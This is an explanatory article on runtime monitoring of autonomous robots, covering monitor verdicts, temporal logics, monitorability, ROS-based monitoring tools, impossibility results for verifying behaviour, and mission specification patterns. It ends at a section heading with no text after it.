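# Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Robots: Checking Task Success and Checking Behaviour

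## What is a runtime monitor, and what can it check?

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a running system and reports whether a stated property holds. The field of runtime verification builds monitors from formally stated properties and uses them to check single executions. The field got its name from a workshop in 2001, but people were monitoring running systems long before then. Maler's *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification* gives the example of a car dashboard, which shows speed, temperature and fuel level.

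Autonomous robots need more than a dashboard, because nobody can list in advance every person, obstacle and fault they will meet. For example, a mobile robot in a factory might have to carry a kit of parts to station B within 600 seconds, stay at least 2 metres from people and keep its battery above 20%. A monitor could check any of these requirements, but they differ in kind, and an alarm about the battery calls for a different reaction from an alarm about a person standing too close.

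### How a run becomes a verdict

As it works, the robot produces events, such as accepting a delivery goal, measuring the distance to the nearest person or opening its gripper. Most of these events stay inside the robot's software until an engineer adds instrumentation, which is code or sensors that make them visible to the monitor. The trace is the sequence of observations from one run. The monitor compares the trace with the property and returns a verdict of satisfied, violated or not yet decided. Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note in *ROSMonitoring 2.0* that some specification languages split the undecided verdict further into partial satisfaction and partial violation.

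An invented run of the kit-carrying robot might go like this:

| Time | Observation | Kit at B within 600 s | Always at least 2 m from people | Battery always above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | goal accepted; nearest person 6 m; battery 48% | not yet decided | not yet decided | not yet decided |
| 210 s | nearest person 1.7 m; battery 41% | not yet decided | violated | not yet decided |
| 540 s | kit released at B; nearest person 4 m; battery 29% | satisfied | violated | not yet decided |
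| 560 s | run ends; nearest person 4 m; battery 28% | satisfied | violated | satisfied |

The distance verdict changes at 210 seconds, and nothing the robot does afterwards can reverse it. The monitor can't settle the battery verdict until the end of the run, because the charge could still drop before then. How early a monitor can reach a verdict depends on the logical form of the property, which theorists describe with the terms safety, liveness and monitorability.

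The trace holds measurements, which can be wrong. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (2026) describes an industrial robot that must not enter the part of a factory where its x or y coordinate exceeds four. The robot estimates its position from measured acceleration, direction and elapsed time, and the monitor has to repeat that estimate. The acceleration readings are noisy, so the monitor has to allow for the noise at every step of the calculation to reach a reliable verdict. Likewise, if the kit-carrying robot's scanner can be off by 0.2 metres, a reading of 2.1 metres doesn't establish that the true distance is more than 2 metres. If a rack hides a worker from the scanner, the worker doesn't appear in the trace, and the monitor raises no alarm however close the robot comes.

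### Testing, model checking and monitoring

Testing exercises the robot, or a simulation of it, in situations that engineers choose, mostly before deployment. Model checking is more ambitious. It takes a mathematical model of the system and searches every possible execution of that model for one that breaks the property. Maler states the difference between model checking and monitoring in terms of sets. Write L(S) for the set of all behaviours that the system S can produce, and L(φ) for the set of all behaviours that satisfy the property φ. A model checker has to establish that

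L(S) ⊆ L(φ),

while a monitor has to establish only whether one observed behaviour w is a member of the second set:

w ∈ L(φ).

Unlike the first formula, the second does not include the system. The monitor therefore needs no model of the robot, and more complex robot software does not make a given trace harder to check. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues report that the computation needed for the membership check grows polynomially with the length of the trace. The inclusion check is typically PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems.

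The drawback is that a monitor checks only the runs it observes, so a thousand runs without an alarm don't guarantee that the next will have none. A survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), accordingly places monitoring among the methods that scale well but guarantee less. Detection can also come late. In the invented run, the monitor reports the breach when the robot is already 1.7 metres from somebody. Maler proposes raising the alarm when the value gets dangerously close to the limit, before it crosses it. An alarm at 2.5 metres would leave the robot some room to turn away.

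Roboticists accept these drawbacks because the alternatives also have serious problems. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell et al., 2019) argues that testing and simulation alone are not enough to show that an autonomous robot is correct or to support its certification. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García et al., 2024) adds some reasons: robots' actions change their surroundings, places with people in them are hard to model, and simulators do not reproduce real-world phenomena well enough.

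According to Maler, model checking needs a faithful model, requirements that define exactly which behaviour is acceptable, and a system small enough to search. He thinks very few systems with physical parts meet the first two conditions. Monitoring doesn't need a model, and it doesn't require the system to be small enough to search. Someone still has to write requirements such as "at least 2 metres", and a monitor gives no warning of a danger that no requirement covers. But an incomplete set of requirements can still be useful, because each one is worth monitoring on its own.

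Runtime monitoring can also be combined with proof. A proof about a robot's decision-making rests on assumptions about the robot's environment. In *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (2021), Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso build monitors from those assumptions to signal the robot's control software when the proof no longer applies. In *Safe-ROS* (2025), Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis prove the monitoring component correct before deployment, then use it to supervise the robot's ordinary autonomous control.

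A monitor uses only traces, so it can treat the controller as a black box. An engineer could replace the kit-carrying robot's hand-written route planner with a learned policy (a trained model that maps the robot's observations to its actions) and leave the distance monitor unchanged. But the monitor must still receive the events it needs. If the old software published a "kit released" message and the new policy only opens the gripper, the delivery monitor needs another source for that event.

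### During the run or after it

An offline monitor reads a recorded trace after the run ends, and an online monitor reads events as they arrive. Offline checking requires little of the robot beyond keeping a log, and the evaluator can move back and forth through the record. Only an online monitor can affect the run in progress, by alerting a supervisor (the person responsible for watching the robot and intervening) or triggering an automatic response.

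That makes timing part of the design. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats detection as ineffective if the response comes too late to intervene safely. It says designers should specify, for each monitored condition, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and the authority that confirms or resolves the event. The update rate is easy to overlook. A robot that drives at 1.5 metres per second and takes one distance reading per second travels 1.5 metres between checks, so it could pass a person closer than the limit allows without the trace showing it.

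### ROS and the design of ROSMonitoring

Much work on robot monitors uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a software platform in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. On the kit-carrying robot, one node might read the scanner while another plans the route. A node can publish messages on a topic that any number of other nodes can subscribe to, or it can offer a service that answers requests one at a time. Longer jobs, such as driving to station B, run as actions. A client node sends a goal to a server, which accepts or rejects it and, if it accepts, sends feedback until the job ends.

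Messages between nodes already provide events that a monitor can check, and *ROSMonitoring* (Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework that uses them. Its main design choice is to separate intercepting messages from judging them. The user lists the relevant topics in a configuration file. A generator then renames each topic on one side only, so that publisher and subscriber no longer share a channel, and places a monitor node between them. In online use, the monitor forwards each message to a separate program, the oracle, which checks it against the property and returns a verdict. The monitor then passes the message on or, in filter mode, withholds it if it violates the property. Where interception is unwelcome, for instance with proprietary code, the monitor can observe messages without intercepting them.

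This split lets users switch the language they write properties in without changing the robot's nodes. Ferrando and colleagues tried the framework on a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity in which a person sent movement commands. The property limited the commanded speed to 10 for turns and 15 for straight movement, values that the team's tests had shown would keep the rover from rolling over. The monitor discarded faster commands before they reached the wheels. Such a filter prevents violations as well as reporting them, but only those visible in a message.

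Intercepting messages delays them, but in a stress test with ten nodes the delay was negligible at 1,000 messages per second. At 5,000 messages per second, a single monitor added about 270% overhead, and using ten monitors, one per topic, reduced the overhead to about 9%.

Messages on different topics can also arrive out of order. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues give the example of a drone whose software should publish the status "warning" when the charge is between 30% and 40%, and "critical" below 30%. If the "critical" message arrives before the reading that caused it, the monitor compares the new status with an old charge, such as 31%, and reports an error that never happened. Their version of the framework holds messages back until every topic has delivered one, then releases the earliest. This can halt the system if one of those topics depends on a message the monitor is holding.

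Support for monitoring actions came last. ROS 2, the current generation of the platform, implements each action through three services and two topics, and a monitor that watches these five channels separately cannot match messages to goals. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, link the channels through the goal's identifier. They tested this on a simulated robot with an arm and gripper, under three rules. The base may start driving only when the arm is in one of two compact poses, and while it drives, the monitor rejects new arm movements and new requests to open the gripper. In one scenario, the robot was carrying a box and received a request to open the gripper two metres into a five-metre drive. It dropped the box when run without the monitor, but the monitor kept the gripper shut and let the drive continue. This required no changes to the navigation or arm software.

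In a separate benchmark, with an oracle that approved everything, monitoring added roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds per action for a single client-server pair. This delay hardly matters for a drive of several minutes, but it matters a good deal for streams of very short actions. The benchmark consisted of such short actions, and as a whole it ran about 6.5 times slower at the median with monitoring.

### Task success, behaviour and assumptions

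"The kit reaches station B within 600 seconds" is a task-success property. It concerns whether the robot reaches, or is progressing towards, its assigned goal, so a new goal needs a new property. "At least 2 metres from people" is a behavioural property. It describes how the robot acts without reference to its current goal, so it still applies when the robot drives back empty. The battery requirement is an assumption, a condition on the robot or its surroundings under which engineers expect the plan to work.

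Fisher and colleagues describe monitors for all of these. One checks whether a robot's movement module actually reached its target. Others enforce limits on speed and proximity near people, which the team tried in ARIAC, a manufacturing competition for robots. Others watch the assumptions in a safety case, the argument and evidence a regulator uses to approve a system. When such an assumption fails, the conditions of approval no longer hold, but they point out that the system is not necessarily unsafe. Similarly, battery level alone does not determine whether the kit-carrying robot will deliver. It very probably will at 19% if it is three metres from station B, but it will not at 80% if it is in front of a locked door. To get closer to checking the task itself, a monitor has to predict. Fisher and colleagues describe a drone monitor that, if it considers only current consumption, warns too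 late for the drone to get home, and they propose using a battery model to forecast the shortfall.

A robot can complete its task without behaving well, and vice versa. The invented run delivered on time but broke the distance rule, while a robot that never leaves its dock may keep its distance but deliver nothing. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven learned policies on simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks, with monitors for rules about contact, grasping, hygiene and the like. Failed runs broke the rules 1.7 to 7 times as often per opportunity as successful ones, so task success and good behaviour are related. But successful runs broke them too, and in plating and serving tasks the rate was higher among successful runs (about 0.10 violations per opportunity) than among all runs (about 0.06). A monitor that checked only task success would have passed the successful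 runs that broke rules. The monitors read object positions and contacts directly from the simulator, which provides better data than would be available in a real kitchen.

The line between task-success and behavioural properties is not sharp, as "deliver without spilling" shows. One rule in *SafeManip* requires every released object to settle, with "no rolling, falling, or spilling". The rule is behavioural because it names no goal and applies to any object. But if the task is to bring a cup of water, a spill violates both the behavioural property and the task property. The classification then depends on the wording. "Never spill" is behavioural because it would still apply if the goal changed, while "bring a full cup to station B" is a task property because it applies only to that goal.

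Paltrinieri and Ferrando's gripper rule is a harder case. It depends on whether the robot has an active navigation goal, but not on which goal, so its monitor has to follow a task's progress to check behaviour. The rule is also less general than it looks, because although it protects a box or a kit, it would prevent a robot from doing a job that requires dropping markers along a route.

Even the same battery formula can express either a behavioural property or an assumption, depending on the reason for the 20% threshold. If the factory set the threshold to protect the battery cells, it is a behavioural property, and the robot should go and charge whatever it is carrying. If 20% is the reserve that the plan allows for reaching station B, it is an assumption, and a robot that drops below it close to the station can reasonably finish the delivery.

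## What can a monitor conclude before the run is over?

In the invented run, the kit-carrying robot broke its distance rule and kept its battery rule, but both rules require something to hold at every moment. Such requirements are safety properties, which means that any violation shows in a finite part of the run. If the robot ever comes closer than 2 metres to somebody, the trace up to that moment proves the breach. A liveness property is one that no finite part of a run can violate. "The robot eventually arrives at station B" is an example, because a robot that has wandered for an hour may still arrive. A safety property need not concern danger. "The robot never prints the same label twice" is also one.

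### Three verdicts in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about the order of events, and it is the standard language for specifying monitors. Its main operators are:

- next p: p holds at the next observation;
- p until q: q holds now or at some later observation, and p holds at every observation before that one;
- eventually q: q holds now or at some later observation;
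- always p: p holds now and at every later observation.

An LTL formula describes an infinite sequence of observations, but a monitor has only the finite beginning that it has read so far. Mascle, Neider and colleagues, in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, describe an influential way of handling this, which Bauer and colleagues introduced. Call the beginning u. The verdict is

- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies the formula;
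- violated, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies it;
- not yet decided, if some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

As long as the robot has kept its distance, the verdict on "always keep clear" stays undecided, because the robot might keep clear forever or come too close a second later. Once it comes too close, no continuation can repair the breach. An unfinished run can therefore refute this property but never confirm it. A monitor can confirm "eventually arrive" for good as soon as the robot arrives. Until then the verdict stays undecided, because the run could always continue to an arrival.

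"Continuation" here means any sequence of observations, including sequences the robot could not produce. If the motor burns out 12 metres from station B, "eventually arrive" remains undecided, because the monitor does not model the motor. Some researchers have added predictions to rule out impossible continuations, but the verdict then depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

For each of these two properties, the monitor is a machine with two states. The machine for "always keep clear" starts in a state labelled "not yet decided" and stays there as long as each reading is at least 2 metres. The first reading below 2 metres moves it to a state labelled "violated", which it never leaves. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) shows the machine for an "eventually" property. This machine also starts undecided, and it stays undecided until the awaited event moves it to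 a state labelled "satisfied", which it never leaves.

Software can build such a machine from any LTL formula. It constructs one automaton that accepts every beginning that can still be continued to satisfy the property, and another that accepts every beginning that can still be continued to violate it. The monitor runs both on the trace. If the first rejects, the property is violated, and if the second rejects, it is satisfied. While both accept, the verdict is undecided. In the worst case the machine's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but none of the machines for the 97 formulas that Mascle and colleagues examined needed more than six states.

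A monitor can't leave a final state, so a final verdict is irrevocable. Francalanza, Aceto and colleagues build this into their definition of a monitor in *A Foundation for Runtime Monitoring*. They call a monitor sound if every violation or satisfaction it reports is real, and complete if it reports every violation and every satisfaction. They regard soundness as the minimum and find completeness too strong a requirement for a large part of the logic they study. The distance monitor, for example, can catch every breach in the trace, but it is incomplete because it can't report satisfaction for a robot that keeps clear for ever.

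The battery verdict could become "satisfied" only because the invented run ended. On an infinite run, it would stay undecided for as long as the charge stayed above 20%. Engineers who want a positive verdict can write an end point into the formula, as in "the charge stays above 20% until the robot docks". If the charge has stayed above 20%, the monitor can report "satisfied" when the robot docks. Mascle and colleagues also mention a four-valued version of LTL. While a property is undecided, the monitor reports what the verdict would be if the run stopped now. This distinguishes a robot that has kept clear so far from one that has not yet arrived, although both properties are undecided.

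### Properties that no finite run settles

Suppose the robot takes requests from several stations, and the factory requires that every request is eventually served. Whatever the robot has done so far, it might go on to serve every request, which would satisfy the requirement, or it might receive a new request and never serve it, which would violate the requirement. The monitor therefore can't reach a verdict, however long the run lasts. The monitor's state machine has a single state, labelled "not yet decided".

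Theorists call the beginning of a run "ugly" if no continuation would ever let the monitor reach a final verdict. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly beginnings. This means a verdict must always remain possible, but the monitor need not ever reach one. "Always keep clear" is monitorable, even though a robot that never breaks the rule never produces a verdict. "Every request is eventually served" is not monitorable, because every beginning is ugly.

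Such formulas were common among the 97 that Bauer and colleagues used to test their method, a set that Mascle and colleagues also use. Bauer and colleagues reported that 43 of the 97 (44%) were not monitorable. All 43 have one-state machines, so a monitor for any of them would output "not yet decided" whatever the system did. The formulas come from a survey by Dwyer of patterns that engineers often use in specifying software. Robot missions have their own patterns, so the 44% figure is not an estimate of how many robot requirements are impossible to monitor.

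The usual remedy is to add a deadline. "Every request is served within 300 seconds" lets the monitor start a clock at each request and report a violation if any clock runs out before the request is served. The monitor can now refute the property but still can't confirm it, since another request may always come. For a single delivery, a deadline guarantees a final verdict. "The kit reaches station B within 600 seconds" is satisfied when the kit arrives, or violated at 600 seconds if it hasn't.

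Maler suggests that liveness without a time limit may not be useful for monitoring. He also points out that a monitor can warn before the deadline by identifying customers who have already waited much of the permitted time, while there is still time to serve them. For the kit, a warning after 450 seconds would leave 150 seconds to send help.

Adding a deadline changes the requirement. If the deadline is 600 seconds, a robot that stops repeatedly for people in the aisle and delivers after 610 seconds has violated the timed property, although it has satisfied "eventually arrives". This is a real failure if the next job needs the kit at 600 seconds, but a false alarm if somebody chose 600 only because the monitor required a number. Monitors for logics with real time also need far more computation during the run than monitors for LTL, as Mascle and colleagues note.

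### Giving up, and settling for less

Some formulas are only partly monitorable. Ferrando and Cardoso give an abstract formula of this kind, which could be read to mean that either the run begins with a delivery order and the kit eventually arrives, or it begins with a patrol order and the robot passes the gate infinitely often. If the run begins with a delivery order, the monitor can conclude that the property holds once the kit arrives. If it begins with a patrol order, the monitor can never reach a verdict, because no finite record of the robot's visits and absences can show whether it will keep returning to the gate. If it begins with neither order, the monitor can report a violation immediately.

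By the usual definition this formula is not monitorable, because the patrol order is an ugly beginning. Many tools would therefore reject it, even though a monitor could check the deliveries. Ferrando and Cardoso propose to build the monitor anyway and stop it once it can no longer reach a final verdict. The monitor can detect this with a simple search of its own state machine for a reachable state with a final verdict. Stopping frees memory and computing time, which can matter on a small robot. It also helps a supervisor, who can plan differently for "not yet decided" and "never going to be decided".

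Mascle and colleagues take another route, through robust LTL (rLTL), which grades violations. Their example is a drone that must remain stable throughout its flight but wobbles in the wind at take-off. An ordinary LTL monitor reports a violation and has nothing more to add. An rLTL monitor gives a separate verdict on each of four statements:

| Statement | At the start | After a shaky take-off | Once the drone has steadied |
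|---|---|---|---|
| stable at every moment | not yet decided | violated | violated |
| stable at every moment from some point on | not yet decided | not yet decided | not yet decided |
| stable again and again without end | not yet decided | not yet decided | not yet decided |
| stable at least once | not yet decided | not yet decided | satisfied |

All 97 formulas in the set are monitorable under rLTL, compared with 54 under LTL. For the formulas that both methods could handle, the rLTL monitors were on average about one and a half times as large as the LTL monitors. They also took longer to build (around 2.6 seconds each instead of 0.1), but this hardly matters because engineers build them only once, before deployment.

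The comparison makes rLTL look better than it is, though, because a formula counts as monitorable in rLTL if just one of the four verdicts can still be settled. For "every request is eventually served", the weakest of the four statements is that at some moment either no request arrives or the robot serves one then or later. The first moment without a request makes that true, so the monitor reaches a verdict, but the supervisor learns nothing about whether the robot serves its requests. Even in the drone example, the last column of the table would be the same whether the drone wobbled for one second in an hour or was steady for only one second. Still, in 76 of the 97 cases the rLTL monitor had more distinct outputs than the LTL monitor, and a supervisor who sees that the drone has steadied at least once knows more than one who sees only "violated".

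### Task and behaviour do not match liveness and safety

It is tempting to equate task-success properties with liveness ("get there eventually") and behavioural properties with safety ("never do that"). Then everything about what an unfinished run can show would carry over, and behaviour would be the part that monitors can refute. But the two divisions are independent, as some requirements for the kit-carrying robot show:

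| Property | Concerns | Can an unfinished run confirm it? | Can an unfinished run refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kit eventually reaches B | task | yes | no |
| The kit reaches B within 600 s | task | yes | yes |
| The robot never sets the kit down anywhere but at B | task | no | yes |
| The robot always stays at least 2 m from people | behaviour | no | yes |
| Whenever the robot stops for a person, it eventually moves again | behaviour | no | no |
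| Whenever the robot stops for a person, it moves again within 30 s of the path clearing | behaviour | no | yes |

The rule about setting the kit down is a task property because it refers to the robot's current goal, but a single breach is enough to refute it. The rule about moving again after a stop is behavioural because it applies whatever the robot is carrying. If that rule has no time limit, a monitor can neither confirm nor refute it during the run, and the same is true of "every request is eventually served".

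People tend to state goals as things to reach and behavioural requirements as things to avoid, so in practice many task properties begin as liveness properties and many behavioural properties as safety properties. But once a task has a deadline, a monitor can also detect its failure in a finite run. The case for monitoring behaviour therefore can't rest on logical form alone, because an engineer can change a task property's form by adding a deadline.

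The two monitors still differ in when they report a violation. If the robot comes too close to someone after 210 seconds, the distance monitor reports it immediately. If the robot gets stuck at that point instead, the delivery monitor will not report a violation until 600 seconds, unless someone has added a warning or a prediction.

### How far the robot is from a different verdict

The verdict "not yet decided" applies both to a robot that has stayed 4 metres from everyone and to one that has just passed somebody at 2.1 metres. Signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic for measured quantities and time limits, can distinguish them by its robustness value, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. Maler explains that one computes this value by replacing each comparison with a difference, so "distance at least 2" becomes distance minus 2. "And" becomes the minimum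 of two values, "or" becomes the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" works like a long chain of "and", so it becomes the minimum over time, and "eventually" becomes the maximum over time.

Suppose the robot has taken four readings in the first 400 seconds of a delivery. Its formulas are "the robot is always at least 2 metres from people during the 600 seconds" and "the robot is at most 0.5 metres from B at some time during the 600 seconds".

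| Reading | Nearest person (m) | Distance minus 2 | Station B (m) | 0.5 minus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | +2.0 | 12 | −11.5 |
| 2 | 2.6 | +0.6 | 7 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 2.3 | +0.3 | 3 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 3.1 | +1.1 | 1.2 | −0.7 |

The values so far are

min(2.0, 0.6, 0.3, 1.1) = +0.3 for keeping clear, and

max(−11.5, −6.5, −2.5, −0.7) = −0.7 for arriving.

For a complete run, a positive value means that the run satisfies the formula and a negative value means that it violates it. This run is not complete, so neither verdict is final. The +0.3 is a minimum, so it can only fall as more readings come in, and it will turn negative if the robot comes within 2 metres of somebody in the remaining 200 seconds. The −0.7 is a maximum, which can only rise, and it will turn positive if the robot gets within half a metre of B in that time. Every delivery begins with a negative value, so this one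 does not yet indicate failure. If neither event happens, both values become final at 600 seconds, and the run will have kept the distance rule but missed the delivery.

Combining the two formulas with "and" gives −0.7, the smaller value, so the result doesn't show the distance margin. Maler points out that the value over time also depends only on the worst moment, regardless of how long the signal stayed near it. A robot that briefly passes one worker at 1.9 metres gets −0.1, and so does a robot that follows a worker at 1.9 metres for ten minutes. Telling the two apart requires measuring duration or an average as well.

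### Noisy and missing observations

The robustness value also shows how much measurement error a verdict can tolerate, because the verdict stays the same if every reading changes by less than that value. With a scanner that can be off by 0.2 metres, a value of +0.3 guarantees that the robot's true distance was at least 2.1 metres at each of the four readings. If the scanner can be off by 0.4 metres, the value no longer guarantees that the verdict is correct. In both cases, the value does not cover what happened between readings.

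Noise is especially harmful when verdicts are irrevocable. If the scanner gives 1.9 metres when the true distance is 2.1, the distance monitor moves to "violated" and stays there, even if every later reading is correct. Similarly, one glitch in the position estimate that places the robot beside station B will permanently satisfy "eventually arrive". A designer can require a margin before the monitor gives a verdict. With an error of 0.2 metres, the monitor would report a breach only for readings below 1.8 metres and treat readings from 1.8 to 2.2 as unclear. It may then fail to report a violation when the robot really does come as close as 1.9 metres.

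Missing observations need a different treatment, because an ordinary LTL monitor counts whatever is absent from the trace as false. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, illustrate the trouble with a simulated rover that inspects barrels in a nuclear facility. The monitor cannot always tell a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or one kind of radiation from another. In their example, barrel 1 has a cut, and there is gamma radiation when the rover heads back to base. Neither the cut nor the radiation reaches the trace. The ordinary monitor then makes two mistakes:

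- It reports as satisfied the property that the rover at some point finds a barrel without a cut and goes on to the next. In fact the barrel was cut.
- It reports as violated the rule that the rover never aborts the mission without gamma radiation. In fact there was gamma radiation.

Ferrando and Malvone replace each statement, such as "there is a cut", with two: one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false". If the monitor can't distinguish cuts from stains, it keeps a single entry for both, which it records as true only when both are present and as false only when both are absent. Otherwise it records neither. Both verdicts in the example then remain undecided. They also prove that, although missing information can keep the new monitor from reaching a verdict, whenever it does report "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with full information would report the same.

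The guarantee holds only if someone has correctly listed what the monitor can't distinguish. In the example of the worker behind the rack, the scanner would have to report that the area is out of sight instead of reporting that nobody is there.

A monitor can sometimes get the missing information by using more resources, such as battery power for another sensor. In the rover example, distinguishing cuts from stains takes 2 units and distinguishing the kinds of radiation takes 3. With a budget of 2, the monitor can distinguish cuts from stains, and it then correctly confirms that the rover found a cut and gave a warning straight afterwards. Ferrando and Malvone also let the monitor reassign its budget during the run. With 3 units at a time, it can't make both distinctions at once, but it can distinguish the kinds of radiation first and cuts from stains later. In their example, the monitor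 detects a violation this way that it would have missed in the opposite order.

### "Has complied so far" and "will always comply"

A factory manager who is about to buy the robot wants to know whether it will keep its distance in every run. One run in which it gets too close proves that it won't, but no number of good runs can prove that it will. Francalanza and colleagues describe a server that sometimes acknowledges a request twice. Seeing this happen once is enough to prove that the server can break a rule against double acknowledgements.

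In the Utrecht University report *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) give two proofs to argue that no observer can verify, for all robots, whether a robot is behaving ethically and legally as it runs, even if the observer can read the robot's program.

The first proof starts from a robot that always obeys the rule, say the 2-metre rule. In every control cycle, the robot now also runs 100 more steps of some unrelated calculation. If the calculation ever finishes, the robot switches to a program that breaks the rule. The robot therefore always complies if and only if the calculation never finishes. An algorithm that could decide whether any given robot will always comply could also decide whether any given calculation will finish. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Even a single robot of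 this kind might be hard to certify. If its calculation searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, proving that the robot will always comply would also prove Goldbach's conjecture.

The calculation may need more and more storage, so the first proof requires a robot with unlimited memory, which van Leeuwen and Wiedermann admit is too strong an assumption in practice. Their second proof drops this assumption and considers a robot about to send an instruction to another robot, when one possible instruction would obey the rule and another would break it. Suppose the observer has a module that takes the programs of both robots and the receiver's state and situation, and always correctly predicts whether the coming instruction will obey the rule. A robot could then be built to consult this module about itself and do the opposite. It would send the forbidden instruction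 if the module predicted compliance, and the permitted one if the module predicted a violation. The module would be wrong in both cases, regardless of how it works.

Both arguments are sound as far as they go, but the second needs a good deal from the checker and the robots:

- The module must always answer yes or no. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann expressly exclude "I don't know", whereas a three-valued monitor can answer "not yet decided".
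- The robot must be able to read the other robot's program and state, and to call the module. If the module runs where the robot can't reach it, and the robot carries no copy, nobody can build the contrary robot in this way.
- The module must work out from the program what the robot is going to send. A monitor that waits until the instruction exists and then judges it leaves the robot no chance to react to the answer.

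The last assumption matters most for runtime monitoring. The filter on the simulated Curiosity rover could prevent violations without predicting anything, because it judged each speed command only after the control software had issued it. Likewise, the distance monitor will report the Goldbach robot's first breach as it would any other robot's. Neither proof rules out a correct verdict on whether a robot has complied so far. That verdict depends on the quality of the observations and on whether somebody can state the rule precisely enough to check. A distance limit is easily precise enough, but "ethical", the main example in the Utrecht report, is not, and van Leeuwen and Wiedermann accept that their module would represent one observer's opinion.

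The impossibility result also applies only to a checker that must work "for all robots". One contrary robot is enough to defeat such a checker, but that doesn't show that an ordinary delivery robot can't be verified. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest limiting the programs that robots may run, as people do for ordinary software. If a controller is simple enough, engineers can then prove that it will always follow a rule, and use monitors like those of Fisher and colleagues to check the proof's assumptions.

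## How is task success monitored?

"Take the kit to station B" is clear enough for a colleague, but a monitor needs a formula about events it can observe, and people easily get the translation wrong. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, give the example of a robot that has to visit the kitchen and the office. Suppose whoever wrote this meant the kitchen first. An expert might then write

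F (kitchen ∧ F office),

where F stands for "eventually". But a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. To exclude that, the expert has to add "not office until kitchen", which keeps the robot out of the office until it has been in the kitchen.

### Mission patterns

To spare engineers such mistakes, Menghi and colleagues compiled a catalogue of 22 patterns, each with a template formula in LTL. They started from 306 robotics papers, which contained 245 mission requirements in natural language, and looked for problems that kept recurring. The patterns fall into three groups:

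- Core movement patterns list places the robot must reach, either once or again and again.
- Avoidance patterns restrict where the robot may go, for example always, after some event, or more than a given number of times.
- Trigger patterns make the robot react when something happens, or wait until it does.

Write a for "the robot is at station A", b for "the robot is at station B" and G for "always". For these two stations, the visiting pattern is

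F a ∧ F b,

and the patrolling pattern is

G F a ∧ G F b.

A visit task requires the robot to reach each of two stations at least once, in any order, while a patrol task requires it to keep returning to both forever. Without deadlines, a monitor can never conclude that a visit has failed, or that a patrol has either succeeded or failed. A factory that wants to monitor a patrol therefore has to set a limit such as "never more than 30 minutes between visits to A".

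Prescribing an order makes some failures visible early. The pattern for visiting A and then B is

F (a ∧ F b) ∧ (¬b U a),

where U stands for "until". If the robot has to collect the kit at A and goes to B first, the monitor can report a violation the moment it arrives at B, without waiting for a deadline.

The avoidance and trigger groups already contain behavioural rules. "Never enter the paint shop" and "when the fire alarm sounds, stop at once" apply whatever the robot is delivering. But the groups do not exactly match the division between task and behaviour. One avoidance pattern requires the robot to visit a place at least a given number of times, which makes sense only for a particular task. One trigger pattern covers requirements such as "when somebody calls, eventually go to the loading bay", which give the robot a new goal.

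Menghi and colleagues could express 1,154 of 1,251 existing mission specifications (92%) with their patterns. However, the catalogue mainly covers movement, because they selected papers and requirements about movement. In the formulas above, b is true when the robot is at station B, so a robot that arrives without the kit satisfies them. To monitor the delivery, an engineer has to replace b with "the kit is at station B" and find a way to observe whether that is true.

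The first catalogue also left out explicit time limits. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2024), in *Mission Specification Patterns for Mobile Robots*, added 22 quantitative patterns for time, energy, reliability and similar measures. They tested these on 21 requirements they had set aside from recent papers. The patterns could express 20, and software could translate 15 of those into a probabilistic logic for planning and model checking.

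A monitor that observes a single run can check only some of these patterns. It can check an upper limit on time or energy, such as a time budget for collecting samples and returning home. It can't check that a robot succeeds in 95% of its missions, because one run can neither confirm nor rule out that rate, which has to be measured over many runs. It also can't check that a robot minimises delivery time, because the trace doesn't show how long the other routes would have taken.

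### Behaviour trees

A formula describes the mission as a whole, while the robot's software usually works through it in steps. Many robots organise these steps in a behaviour tree, a structure that game developers first used to animate characters. The controller repeatedly runs through the tree from the top, and each node it visits returns success, failure or running. The nodes at the ends of the branches, called leaves, act or check a condition, and the other nodes combine the results. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the usual rules:

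| Node | Success | Failure | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | the action is complete | the action is impossible to complete | the action is under way |
| Condition | the condition is true | the condition is false | never |
| Sequence | all children succeed | one child fails | one child is running |
| Fallback | one child succeeds | all children fail | one child is running |
| Parallel, needing M of N children | at least M succeed | more than N − M fail | otherwise |

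The tree for the kit-carrying robot might be a sequence of "collect kit", "drive to B" and "release kit". "Drive to B" could be a fallback node that tries the main aisle first and then the side aisle. If a pallet blocks the main aisle, that branch returns failure, but the fallback node moves on to the side aisle and returns running. Sending the supervisor an alarm for every failed leaf would report many problems the robot was already solving, so the status of the top node is a better indicator of how the task is going.

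That status resembles a monitor's three verdicts, with "running" in place of "not yet decided". It has the same weakness, because a stuck robot may keep returning "running". *BehaVerify* (2026), a verification tool for behaviour trees, therefore supports trees with LTL monitors in their leaves, which can check whether the tree is making progress.

### Dividing a recorded run into parts

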